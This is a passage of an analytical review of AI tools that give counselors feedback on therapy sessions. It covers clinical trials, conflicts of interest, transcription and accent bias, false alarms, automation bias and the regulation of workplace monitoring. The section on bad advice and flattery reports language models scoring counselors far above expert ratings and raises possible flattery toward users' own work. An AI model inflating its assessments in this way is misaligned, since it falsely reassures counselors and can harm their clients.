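If the direct comparison favors CBTpro, it will be the best evidence so far that automated feedback can help counselors build alliances. It would mean that practice on simulated clients carried over to real people, many of whom find it hard to trust anyone. The effect on alliance might still be indirect, because a client whose paranoia eases for any reason may start to trust the therapist more. The comparison also could not show how much the feedback contributed, because the CBTpro group got extra practice too.

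### Automated feedback with 32 hours of training

The same problem is more serious in a British study that combined automated feedback with a demanding training program. In *The feasibility and acceptability of automated feedback and deliberate practice*, Malins, Figueredo and Saxon (2026) followed nine National Health Service therapists for ten weeks. The therapists included psychologists and cognitive behavioral therapists, some from a service for common mental health problems and others from specialist clinics.

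According to *Automated Feedback on Psychological Therapies*, the Health Research Authority's official summary, the therapists spent about three hours a week on individual practice, one-to-one supervision and small-group practice, for a total of 32 hours. They also invited their clients to have sessions recorded. Software analyzed the recordings and predicted whether each client's anxiety or depression was likely to improve, so that therapists could see which clients and sessions to work on.

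The nine therapists' skills improved by 2.57 standard deviations, a very large effect. However, this figure measures change in the same people from before to after the program, so it cannot be compared with the differences between groups in other studies. Some of the gain may have come from taking a similar skills test more than once. The therapists also came to see the program as more acceptable and credible.

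The researchers compared 97 clients the therapists saw in the ten weeks before the program with 79 they saw during it. The share with reliable improvement rose from 58% to 61% for depression and from 65% to 75% for anxiety. Neither rise was statistically significant. If we treat the clients as independent, the 95% confidence interval runs from 12 percentage points worse to 18 better for depression, and from about 3 points worse to 23 better for anxiety.

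A rise from 65% to 75% would be valuable, but a study would need about 330 clients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The comparison may also understate the training's effect, because therapists were still learning during the ten weeks, and clients in the first few weeks saw therapists who had hardly started. But there was no control group, and the clients in the second period may have been easier to treat.

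The summary does not list the alliance among the outcomes the researchers measured. This is unfortunate, because skill improved so much that even a small study might have detected an effect on the alliance.

Even the improvement in skill reveals little about automated feedback. All nine therapists received the whole program at once, so the study can't separate the effect of the feedback from that of practice and supervision. The therapists also used a worksheet, alongside the feedback, to identify the skills they lacked, according to an outline of an interview about the study, *A Study on Translating Therapist Skills into Client Improvement*, published by Daryl Chow, a psychologist who has written a book with Malins. A therapist could have found a weakness with the worksheet, practiced for 32 hours and improved without learning anything from the software.

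Malins and colleagues plan a larger randomized trial. If it compares only the whole program with ordinary practice, it will show whether the program works but not whether the software adds to the effect. Testing that would require a third group of therapists who do the same training without automated feedback. The German DeeP trial uses this kind of design to separate the effects of deliberate practice from those of structured feedback given by people.

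### Clients who say no

A more basic reason to doubt that the software caused much of the improvement is that relatively few clients agreed to let it analyze their sessions. According to the Health Research Authority, many had concerns about AI and about trusting the system. The software therefore probably never analyzed the sessions of most of the 79 clients whose outcomes the study reports.

A clinic can require counselors to use a tool despite their own worries about monitoring, but it cannot reasonably require clients to accept one. If one client in five agrees, a therapist with 20 clients would receive feedback on four of them.

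Those four are also unlikely to be typical. In this study the therapists asked for consent, and a client who is wary of the therapist has an obvious reason to refuse. The recordings may come mostly from clients who already trust their therapist, so the software would miss the weak alliances it was supposed to find. Nobody seems to have tested this, although researchers could easily do so by asking every client to rate the alliance on paper and comparing those who accepted the recording with those who declined.

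Refusal also limits what the other trials can show. The 2023 version of the CBTpro entry excluded clients who would not let the clinic record their sessions. Among people with paranoia, those who refuse could be a large and important group, and the clients who remained may have been more trusting than most people with psychosis. Project AFFECT, a trial in Philadelphia, likewise accepted only clients who agreed to let their recordings be used for research.

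Consent was easier to get in a trial at a clinic in Missouri, where 47 of the 72 clients whom staff approached (65%) agreed to take part, though about half of them could expect to be in a group without AI. Clients might agree more often if they knew who would hear the recording and when the clinic would delete it. Malins and colleagues conclude that developers have to address clients' concerns before more clients will take part.

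### Feedback combined with help with paperwork

The Missouri trial tested software from Eleos Health. *Effects of an Artificial Intelligence Platform for Behavioral Interventions* (Sadeh-Sharvit et al., 2023) reports on its use during the first two months of therapy for depression or anxiety. Twenty-three clients had therapists who used the software and 24 had therapists who did not.

The software transcribed and summarized each session. It gave the therapist feedback on techniques, including a breakdown of CBT skills and who had spoken more. It also graphed the client's answers to symptom questionnaires and drafted the progress note, a record that therapists have to write after every session.

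Any of these features might help clients. Graphs of symptoms are a form of progress feedback, which has had modest success without any analysis of sessions. Quicker notes may leave a therapist less tired and distracted, and one therapist said the software "allowed for more time to engage with the client". With the software, notes arrived an average of 14 hours after the session, compared with 69 hours without it. If clients did better, the feedback on technique would be one of several possible reasons.

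It isn't clear that clients did better with Eleos. Depression scores fell by 34% with the software and 20% without it, and anxiety scores fell by 29% and 8%. Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues conclude that outcomes were better with Eleos, but their tests of whether the groups changed differently over time were not significant for either depression or anxiety. They rely instead on the effect size within each group (for depression, 0.82 with Eleos and 0.34 without it), the same kind of evidence that Lyssn offers for the alliance. Only 16 clients in each group provided outcomes, and the 95% confidence interval for each of these effect sizes includes zero.

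The difference in attendance is harder to dismiss. Clients whose therapists used the software attended an average of 5.24 sessions over the two months, compared with 3.14 for the others. However, therapists could choose which group they joined. The six in the Eleos group and the eight in the other did not differ significantly in profession or experience, but therapists who volunteer for new software may also be more enthusiastic or better organized, which could be enough to keep clients coming. Randomizing the clients does not solve this problem, because those assigned to the software were also assigned to therapists who had chosen it.

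The trial did not measure the alliance. Its closest measures were clients' answers to two questions at the end, about their satisfaction and how helpful therapy had been. Satisfaction was almost the same in both groups (4.50 and 4.43 out of 5), while helpfulness was slightly lower with the software (4.25, versus 4.57 without it). Neither difference was significant. Attendance is not a reliable sign of a better alliance, because clients may also attend more sessions if they have a more flexible job or a therapist who sends reminders.

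The researchers also could not tell whether the feedback made therapists more skilled, because the software did not record the control group's sessions for comparison. One therapist felt "more aware of my use of CBT", and that awareness could improve technique, but the trial contains no evidence that it did.

The paper also shows signs of careless reporting. The control group's depression and anxiety scores after one month have the same mean (5.89) and standard deviation (4.34), probably because someone copied one set of figures in place of the other. With so few clients, such a mistake could change how the groups appear to have progressed.

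### Forecasts in a large trial

A much larger trial tested software that forecasts clients' progress. In *Incorporating a deep-learning client outcome prediction tool as feedback*, Hisler, Young and colleagues (2024) randomized therapists in an English public service and analyzed data from 51 therapists and 2,394 clients. The clients worked through an online CBT program for depression or anxiety. About every two weeks a therapist reviewed their progress and usually sent a short written message.

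Once a client had filled in at least three symptom questionnaires, half of the therapists could see a forecast of whether the client would improve, in five categories from "very unlikely" to "very likely". The software was trained on the records of more than 45,000 earlier clients, and its forecasts had been right about 84% of the time. It did not analyze anything the therapist wrote, so it gave no feedback on the therapist's conduct. But Malins and colleagues' program also depended on therapists doing something useful when they learn that a client is unlikely to improve, and this trial tests whether they do.

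Overall, clients' depression and anxiety improved no more when therapists had the forecasts, although clients used more of the online program. Among clients who were forecast not to improve, more had a reliable improvement in depression if their therapist could see the forecast. This finding fits the older research on progress feedback, but it came from a secondary analysis, and there was no matching benefit for anxiety.

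The forecasts used questionnaires that clients were already filling in, so the researchers did not need to persuade clients to accept recordings. The service treated the study as an evaluation of its own work and gave the researchers only anonymous data, so the researchers did not seek each client's consent. This helps explain why the study could include over 2,000 clients when others struggled to include a few hundred. The researchers did not measure the alliance either, and a relationship that consists mostly of 150-word messages may differ from one in a therapy room.

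### Project AFFECT

Of these trials, Project AFFECT has the best design for isolating the effect of automated feedback on real sessions. *Enhancing the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy in community mental health* (Creed, Salama and colleagues, 2022) describes the trial's plan. The trial took place in public clinics in Philadelphia, with therapists whom the University of Pennsylvania had already trained in CBT.

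That training raised the share of therapists competent in CBT, by the standard of a widely used rating scale, from 2% to about 80%. But the trainers stopped rating sessions after six months, and skills tend to fade without feedback. A human rating costs $100 to $125 per session, which is more than the clinic earns from the session. Lyssn therefore trained software on 2,494 rated sessions to score the same 11 skills, such as setting an agenda and understanding the client.

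Creed and colleagues chose a stepped-wedge design, in which every clinic eventually gets the software, in random order. All five clinics would begin by recording sessions without seeing any scores. Every two months, a researcher would open a sealed envelope with the name of the next clinic to start. After that, that clinic's therapists and supervisors could see transcripts and scores, and would review the reports together in supervision.

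The clinics still waiting for the software show what would have happened without it. If the city opened a new crisis service in the fifth month and clients everywhere began to do better, clients at the waiting clinics would improve too, and the researchers would not credit the software. Malins and colleagues compared one period with another in the same clinics, so they could not rule this out. The Philadelphia trial also records sessions the same way in both phases, so therapists who try harder because they are being recorded do so with or without the scores.

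The design is weak with only five clinics. If one clinic starts using the software every two months, all five would have it after about ten months of the planned 18, leaving none for comparison. A change of manager at one clinic could also distort the result, because each clinic is a fifth of the trial.

The researchers planned for 50 therapists, 1,875 clients and 18,750 sessions, which would have given them an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.15 standard deviations on clients' symptoms. The trial ended up much smaller. *Using AI to Improve Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*, an older copy of the registry entry, lists an estimated 1,957 participants. Syfrah's copy from March 2026 lists 449, and that number may include therapists and supervisors as well as clients.

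The trial has less than a quarter of its planned participants. If the number of therapists fell in the same proportion, the smallest effect the trial can reliably detect roughly doubles, to about 0.3. Few forms of feedback have improved clients' symptoms by that much. If the trial finds no benefit for clients, it will be hard to tell whether the feedback didn't help or the trial was too small to detect a benefit.

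The trial finished in January 2026. By late March, the registry entry had no results and listed only one publication, the trial plan. Its eight main outcomes cover therapists' CBT skills, clients' depression and anxiety, dropout, and four questionnaires on what staff think of the software. The alliance is not a registered outcome, so the results will include it only if the researchers measured it without registering it.

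The circularity objection applies to the measure of skill, because the same software will produce both the therapists' feedback scores and the measure of whether they improved. The sessions are recorded, so experts could easily check the result by rating 200 of them, half from each phase, without knowing which phase each came from. That would cost $20,000 to $25,000 at Creed and colleagues' prices.

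Measuring the alliance would have taken even less effort. Clients were already answering 16 questions about their symptoms before every session, which takes two or three minutes, and the short WAI has 12 questions. Independent observers could still rate the alliance from the recordings, but they would have to work with the research team because, according to the entry, the team will not share data on individual participants.

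### Who runs and pays for the trials

Companies that sell the software, or people with a stake in them, helped run most of these trials. Lyssn's chief executive, David Atkins, is one of Project AFFECT's two principal investigators. The other, Torrey Creed of the University of Pennsylvania, was a paid consultant to Lyssn and owned part of the company when the project began, according to a disclosure in Lyssn's *First AI study of its kind now underway* (2021). Two employees of Eleos Health and an unpaid adviser to the company co-wrote the paper on the Eleos trial. Hisler and colleagues worked at Amwell, which owns the online program in their trial.

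The trials were publicly funded but not independent. The US National Institute of Mental Health paid for both CBTpro and Project AFFECT through a scheme for small businesses that work with research institutions. The grant for Project AFFECT went to Lyssn itself, according to *Improving the quality of cognitive behavioral therapy using AI feedback*. This is a sensible way to fund the development of a product, but it is less suited to testing whether the product works, since the company would lose money if a trial found that it didn't.

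Researchers with a financial interest can still report accurate results. Amwell's researchers reported that their forecasts made no overall difference to clients' symptoms, which can't have been the result the company wanted. The interest matters more when researchers can choose what to measure or which comparison to emphasize. In both the CBTpro and Eleos trials, the favorable claims rest largely on changes within each group.

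Enthusiasm can have a similar effect even when no company is involved. Public bodies funded the study by Malins and colleagues, and one of the organizations that supported it, NIHR ARC East Midlands, announced the results in *Deliberate practice training approach could improve effectiveness of psychological therapy* (2026). The announcement reports the rise in clients' improvement rates without mentioning that it was not statistically significant. It also says that the software identified "off-track" sessions with about 90% accuracy, but not that most clients declined to let the software analyze their sessions.

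The CBTpro team has said it will share anonymous data through a national archive. If the data include the alliance ratings, an independent researcher could compare the groups on alliance, which Lyssn's summary does not do.

### The trials side by side

| Study | Design | Sample | Feedback | Skill result | Alliance result | Client outcome | Who paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBTpro, as summarized by Lyssn | Randomized; course with or without CBTpro | 601 participants, 13 sites | Scores on spoken practice with simulated clients | Improved compared with standard training, according to Lyssn; no figures | Improved significantly with CBTpro and not without it; no comparison between groups | Same pattern for recovery and paranoia | US National Institute of Mental Health, through a grant shared with Lyssn |
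| Malins and colleagues | Before and after, no control group | 9 therapists; 97 clients before, 79 during | Forecasts from recorded sessions, with 32 hours of training | Rose by 2.57 standard deviations | Not among the listed measures | Reliable improvement 58% to 61% for depression, 65% to 75% for anxiety; neither significant | British public health and research bodies |
| Eleos, by Sadeh-Sharvit and colleagues | Randomized clients, but therapists chose their group | 47 clients, 14 therapists | Comments on technique, with symptom graphs and draft notes | Not measured | Not measured | More sessions attended; no significant difference in symptoms | Eleos supplied the software and employed two authors |
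| Project AFFECT, planned by Creed and colleagues | Stepped wedge | 1,875 clients planned; 449 participants enrolled | Scores for 11 CBT skills in real sessions | No results by March 2026 | Not a registered outcome | No results by March 2026 | US National Institute of Mental Health, through a grant to Lyssn |
| Hisler and colleagues | Randomized therapists | 51 therapists, 2,394 clients | Forecasts from symptom questionnaires | Not measured | Not measured | No overall difference; a benefit for depression among clients expected not to improve | Amwell employed the researchers and owns the program |

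## When the feedback is wrong

The clinic trials compared average results, so even a good result could hide harm from sessions in which the feedback misled the therapist. The errors also have different causes and may need different fixes. A better microphone will prevent some misheard words, but it won't help if a program transcribes a good reply perfectly and then advises against it.

### Misheard words

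Speech recognition often fails on sounds like "mm-hm" and "uh-uh." *Assessing the Reliability, Accuracy, and Relevance of Artificial Intelligence Speech Recognition*, a 2026 review, describes tests in which Google's and Amazon's systems got such sounds wrong in over 90% of cases. If a counselor asks whether a sleep diary would be useful and the software leaves out the client's mumbled "uh-uh," the transcript shows a counselor proposing a task and a client raising no objection.

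Software with a low average error rate can still make serious mistakes. In *AI-generated documentation of psychiatric interviews* (2026), the software got only 9.4% of words wrong. But when one patient correctly spelled "radio" backward in a test of concentration, the transcript included just three of the five letters, so anyone who read it would think the patient had failed.

Some transcription programs also add words that nobody said. *Transcription Accuracy of Automatic Speech Recognition for Orthodontic Clinical Records* reports invented text in 28.5% of transcripts from an older version of Whisper, but in none from the newer GPT-4o Transcribe. Better software may therefore largely solve this problem.

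Mistakes about who is speaking may last longer. In *Accuracy of large language model transcription of simulated physician-patient verbal interactions*, the software made these mistakes in 7.3% of turns on average, with a range of 1.2% to 18.4% across 12 conversations. At the average rate, a 200-turn session would contain about 15 of them. Louie and colleagues surveyed 25 students in the doctoral class that used the CARE training system, and 10 complained of inaccurate transcripts.

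Speech recognition errors affect some people much more than others. In *Connecting the Dots*, Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested 16 speech recognition systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight sets of recordings. In each set, they compared a standard accent with the accent the systems handled worst. The average gap in word error rate ranged from 9 percentage points, for Irish English compared with standard southern British English, to 26 points, for Vietnamese English compared with mainstream American English.

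The gap narrowed significantly over the years in only two of the eight sets. Metzger and colleagues used the accent that was transcribed worst in each set, so they found larger gaps than most speakers would experience. But much of the speech was read aloud, which is easier to transcribe than conversation. On unscripted speech, some of the latest systems still had a gap of about 20 points.

*Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (2026) describes similar problems for speakers of African American English, and leaves open whether larger models and more data will solve them. So a clinic should not count on the next version of its software to work equally well for all its clients. The clinic can find out whether it does by having someone check transcripts from clients with different accents.

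### Wrong scores and unsuitable standards

Software can also misjudge what it has transcribed correctly. *Automated Fidelity Monitoring of Lay-Delivered Mental Health Interventions Using Large Language Models* (Lilan, Mochama and colleagues, 2026) tested a program that scores group sessions for secondary school students in Kenya. The group leaders were young adults with brief training, and the groups switched between English, Kiswahili and Sheng, a Kenyan urban slang. Supervisors and the software rated 52 sessions from 1 to 7 on six scales.

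The supervisors and the software disagreed most about whether leaders had covered the required parts of the session, such as explaining confidentiality. The supervisors' average rating was 6.14 and the software's was 3.23, and the two ratings differed by more than a point in 94% of sessions. Lilan and colleagues think the software applied the script too literally. If a leader explained confidentiality in Sheng and in their own words, a supervisor would accept it, but the software might miss it because it didn't match the scripted sentence. The researchers did not test this explanation. Transcription errors may also have contributed, since the word error rate was 34% in a separate set of sessions.

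The software rated the leaders' skill higher than the supervisors did (6.46 versus 5.87) and their thoroughness lower (4.81 versus 5.78). The researchers suggest that it gave credit for open questions and reflections regardless of whether students had time to think. A program that counted the reflections in the delivery driver's session would make a similar mistake.

On three of the scales, the software's ratings were within a point of the supervisors' in 71% to 79% of sessions. Lilan and colleagues believe the software could already support supervisors' decisions on two of these scales, which concern keeping to the prescribed content. But the supervisors rated most sessions close to 6, so a program that gave every session a 6 would probably have done as well. There was no clear evidence on any of the six scales that the software could distinguish better sessions from worse ones.

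In Kenya the software was mostly too harsh, but it can also be too lenient in some languages. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026), language models scored the same content in 23 languages, and scores shifted by about half a point on a 5-point scale, with higher scores for languages that had less text available for training. The models still picked the better of two answers over 90% of the time, so a developer who checked only this would not notice the shift. The study did not use counseling transcripts, but if the same thing happens in counseling, a clinic that uses one cut-off for every language will miss more of the weak sessions in the languages that receive higher scores.

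Cultural differences can affect the accuracy of feedback even when everyone speaks the same language. Chen and colleagues warn that a model may misclassify a client's cultural restraint as disengagement, though they did not measure how often this happens.

Feedback may also judge counselors by the standards of a therapy they aren't practicing. Many psychodynamic therapists deliberately let the client decide where to begin, so they would score low on agenda-setting on a CBT scale. The score would be accurate, but treating it as a fault would be a mistake. No study covered here reports how often counselors receive feedback based on an unsuitable standard, but a clinic can avoid much of it by choosing which scales to switch on.

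### Bad advice and flattery

A program may identify a real weakness and then recommend something worse than what the counselor did. Researchers have measured this problem far less than the accuracy of scores. The best figure comes from the CARE training system, where, in one case in ten, experts did not think the feedback would help train novices.

Bhat, whose evaluator agreed very closely with human raters, checked whether the advice was consistent with the scores, but that does not show whether the advice was good. Bhat also gave the feedback to a language model playing a novice therapist. The model's average score rose only from 1.18 to 1.44 out of 5 for motivational interviewing, and from 0.83 to 1.01 out of 6 for CBT. The advice may have been poor, or the model may have kept following its instructions to act like a novice.

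Advice may also vary with the client's background. Da Silva and colleagues cite a study in which language models made different psychiatric recommendations for patients of different races with otherwise comparable cases. They warn that incorrect feedback could reinforce a trainee's mistakes.

Flattery is harder to notice because it is pleasant to receive. *Distinct Profiles of Run-to-Run Score Reliability and Expert-Panel Alignment* (Kiuchi, Fujimoto and colleagues, 2025; revised August 2026) compared four recent language models with 15 counseling experts. All rated the same 18 simulated sessions in Japanese, in which older language models played both counselor and client. The experts' average rating for overall quality was about 2.9 out of 5, while the four models' averages ranged from about 4.1 to 4.9.

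Claude Opus 4.8 matched the experts almost exactly on partnership, meaning how well the counselor works with the client as an equal. But all four models scored counselors 0.9 to 1.5 points too high on responding to clients who argued against changing. If this also happens with real sessions, counselors will be falsely reassured about how they handle the moments of resistance that put the alliance at risk.

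The models were rating strangers' transcripts, so this is evidence of generous scoring rather than flattery. Flattery could inflate scores further when users submit their own work. Researchers could test for it by submitting the same transcript twice, once as the user's own work and once as somebody else's.

### Why most warnings can be false

Even a fairly accurate tool can produce mostly false alarms if weak alliances are uncommon. If 15 of 100 sessions have a weak alliance, and the tool correctly classifies about 80% of those sessions and 80% of the rest, it will flag about 12 sessions correctly and 17 incorrectly.

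| | Weak alliance | Good alliance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 | 17 | 29 |
| No warning | 3 | 68 | 71 |

The tool flags 12 of the 15 weak alliances (80%) and misses 3. It also wrongly flags 17 of the 85 good sessions (20%). Because good sessions are so much more common, 59% of the 29 warnings are false.

The warnings are still informative. A session with a warning has a 41% chance of a weak alliance, compared with 15% for a session picked at random and 4% for one without a warning. A supervisor with time to watch five recordings would find about two weak alliances if all five sessions had warnings, and on average fewer than one if they were picked at random.

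Better counselors get a higher proportion of false warnings. If only 5 of a counselor's 100 sessions have a weak alliance, the same tool gives 4 correct warnings and 19 false ones, so 83% of its warnings are false. Current tools are also less accurate than this imaginary one. A correlation of .5 between a tool's scores and clients' ratings is about the best result so far. If both follow bell curves, a tool with that correlation that gave 29 warnings would identify only about 9 of the 15 weak alliances.

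The harm from a false alarm depends on what the counselor does next. Suppose one of the 17 concerns a woman whose husband has just died. She said little for most of the hour and was grateful that the counselor did not press her, but the software classified her short answers as withdrawal. If the counselor begins the next session by asking how the last one was for her, she can say that it helped, and the warning has taken up only two minutes. But if the counselor responds to the warning by filling the silences with questions, she loses the quiet that was helping her. After a few such mistakes, the counselor may start ignoring the warnings, including the correct ones.

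One of the three missed sessions might involve a client who thanks the counselor warmly but has decided that therapy is a waste of time. The counselor notices him glance at the clock and means to ask about it. That evening the software estimates the bond at 4.3 out of 5, so the counselor no longer plans to ask, and the client cancels his next appointment. This feedback is worse than no feedback, because without it the counselor might have asked. If the counselor had noticed nothing, the high score would have changed little.

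A counselor can limit both kinds of harm by checking with the client after a warning and by taking a specific doubt seriously even when the score is good.

### Do counselors notice the errors?

Counselors can easily spot some errors. They usually remember who said what, and counselors at the Indian crisis hotline often deleted parts of the software's drafts. But a wrong alliance score is hard to recognize because the counselor does not know how the client felt, which is also why the counselor wanted feedback.

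In an early interview study, *It's hard to argue with a computer*, Hirsch, Soma and Merced (2018) recruited 10 novice and 11 experienced counselors. Each recorded a mock motivational interviewing session and received a report from CORE-MI, a program that labeled what they said and scored qualities such as empathy. Novices seemed willing to accept the scores because they thought the software was objective, while experienced counselors seemed more likely to question a score that didn't match their own impression.

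Experienced counselors were not necessarily right to do so, since their impressions can be wrong too. But novices are the main users of training software and the least able to judge it. Some participants also had difficulty understanding what the measures meant, which makes mistakes even harder to notice.

Northeastern University's *How good is your therapist?* (2018) reports that an automated feedback system had "about 90 percent accuracy compared to a human expert". Tad Hirsch, who led the work, warned that the system was not infallible and encouraged therapists to speak up when they disagreed with it. All 21 counselors in the study thought it could be useful for feedback and supervision. However, Hirsch and colleagues only asked for opinions and did not plant errors to test whether counselors would notice them.

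Researchers have tested how incorrect AI advice affects doctors. In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (2023), Jabbour and colleagues asked 457 American clinicians to diagnose patients from written cases and X-rays. Their accuracy was 73% without help and fell by about 11 percentage points when they saw predictions from a deliberately biased program. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues gave advice from a language model to 44 doctors in Pakistan who had been trained to use AI. Doctors whose advice contained deliberate errors in three of six cases scored about 73%, compared with 85% for those whose advice had no planted errors.

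None of the studies covered here deliberately gave counselors wrong feedback on building an alliance. Counselors might defer to the software less than doctors do, because they were in the conversation themselves, or more, because no later test shows whether the software was right. In a fairly simple experiment, researchers could reverse some of the feedback on practice chats, see whether trainees follow the reversed feedback in the next chat, and tell them afterwards which comments were wrong.

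People who work in clinics have anticipated some of these problems. For *Knowledge and attitudes toward an artificial intelligence-based fidelity measurement*, Creed, Kuo and colleagues (2022) held focus groups with 18 community therapists and 12 clinical leaders about software that scores CBT sessions. According to an earlier version of the paper by Creed, Oziel and colleagues (2020), participants were positive about the software from the start and more positive after seeing it. They thought it would help with supervision and training.

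Participants doubted that Lyssn's product could rate sensitivity to cultural differences, or rapport and nonverbal communication, which bear directly on the alliance. They also worried about privacy and about how low scores would affect therapists' confidence, and they wanted to see which moments in the session had led to each score. Because the authors include Hirsch and Lyssn's chief executive, participants may have been polite about the product, which makes their criticisms more credible.

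### When employers see the scores

Four of the 21 counselors who tried CORE-MI feared that employers would misuse it, and surveillance is one of the main themes of *It's hard to argue with a computer*. A score can be useful as private advice but unfair as a measure of performance. The imaginary tool above would give a counselor whose clients are all satisfied about four warnings in every 20 sessions. A manager who investigated everyone with three warnings would therefore soon be investigating every counselor, including those whose clients are all satisfied.

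Ranking counselors by their average scores avoids some of this, but it does not remove errors that affect one counselor more than another. If the software scores sessions in one language half a point higher, a counselor who works in that language may rank well above an equally good counselor who works in another. A counselor who takes on the most distrustful clients will also tend to rank lower, even if the scores are accurate.

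Ranking also gives counselors a stronger reason to aim for high scores from the software. Even in the doctoral class, where little depended on the scores, one student worried about having "learned how to orient towards receiving positive feedback from CARE" instead of supporting a person.

Illinois has regulated the use of AI in therapy since August 2025 under its Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act. If sessions are recorded or transcribed, a licensed professional must tell the client in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and then get the client's consent, before using AI to support the therapy. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent, and the client can withdraw consent later.

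The Act also forbids professionals to let AI "detect emotions or mental states". It is unclear whether this covers software that estimates how close a client feels to the counselor. A clinic in Illinois should get legal advice before using such software, even if its clients consent.

These rules mainly protect clients, who often refuse, as the British study of automated feedback found. They do not address what an employer may do with a counselor's scores, but the European Union's AI Act does. It classifies AI systems as high-risk if they are meant to monitor and evaluate workers' performance, or to help decide on promotion or dismissal. Employers must inform workers before using such a system and assign competent people to oversee it. Workers also have a right to an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them.

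These duties were originally due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them until as late as December 2027. A tool that shows its scores only to the counselor may not count as evaluating workers, which is another reason to keep the scores private.

Since February 2025, the AI Act has also banned most systems that infer workers' emotions. The Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as the face or voice. Software that judged from a counselor's tone whether they were bored or irritated might be illegal, while software that reads only the transcript probably is not. Clinicians point out that transcripts do not record tone, and the ban makes this weakness harder to fix.

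### How well the safeguards work

Many tools quote the passages on which a score is based, as the therapists in the focus groups wanted. This helps counselors find transcription errors. For example, a counselor who sees "uh-huh" quoted as agreement may remember that the client said "uh-uh". Quoting passages does much less to make the score more accurate. In the 2024 study by Li and colleagues, asking GPT-4 to cite evidence barely improved the accuracy of its alliance scores.

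An accurate quotation can also support a wrong conclusion. The client who arrived late did thank the counselor for waiting, but felt little bond. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, the biased program lowered clinicians' accuracy by about 11 points, and still by about 9 when they could see which parts of the X-ray it had relied on. Quotations also can't show a counselor which subjects never came up.

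Software could instead show how uncertain its scores are. Developers could compare past scores with clients' own ratings and report, for example, that about four in ten sessions with the same score had a weak alliance. They would need to check that figure separately for different languages and accents, and it is unknown whether counselors would interpret it correctly. This method would be better than running the software several times and reporting the range of scores, because a narrow range could give counselors false confidence. Kiuchi and colleagues ran each of their four models three times per session and found that more consistent scores were not necessarily closer to the experts'.

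Averaging feedback over many sessions reduces random error but does little to reduce bias. The averages also come too late to help a client who is about to quit.

A supervisor can consider things that the software can't, such as the client's history. In the Kenyan program, the reports went only to supervisors, who decided what to pass on. This is sensible, but a planned trial has yet to test whether it improves the leaders' skills or helps students. Supervisors are also imperfect judges. Pairs of them in the Kenyan study agreed at 0.42 to 0.60, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

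Checking the warnings also takes time. If the software flags 29 of every 100 hour-long sessions, a supervisor would need 29 hours to watch them all and would spend 17 of those hours on false alarms. In practice, supervisors would watch short extracts or rely on the software's summary. Doctors defer to wrong advice, so supervisors probably do too. A clinic could reduce this by having supervisors rate an extract before they see the software's score, just as the raters in Kenya rated sessions without seeing its scores. da Silva and colleagues conclude that human supervisors remain responsible for clinical risk and for ethical and cultural judgment, but a supervisor who has seen only the software's summary is poorly placed to carry out that responsibility.

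Counselors should be able to contest a score, especially if an employer can see it. Someone with no stake in the result would have to review the recording, and the counselor should not be penalized for asking. None of the studies covered here measured how often counselors contest scores or how often they are right. The novices in the CORE-MI study were inclined to believe the software, so novices may be the least likely to contest a score even though they most need to be able to.

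By recording these disputes, a clinic could see which accents, languages and kinds of therapy cause the most trouble. The record would miss most errors in the counselor's favor, though, because counselors rarely contest a score for being too high. The clinic would have to ask clients to find those errors.
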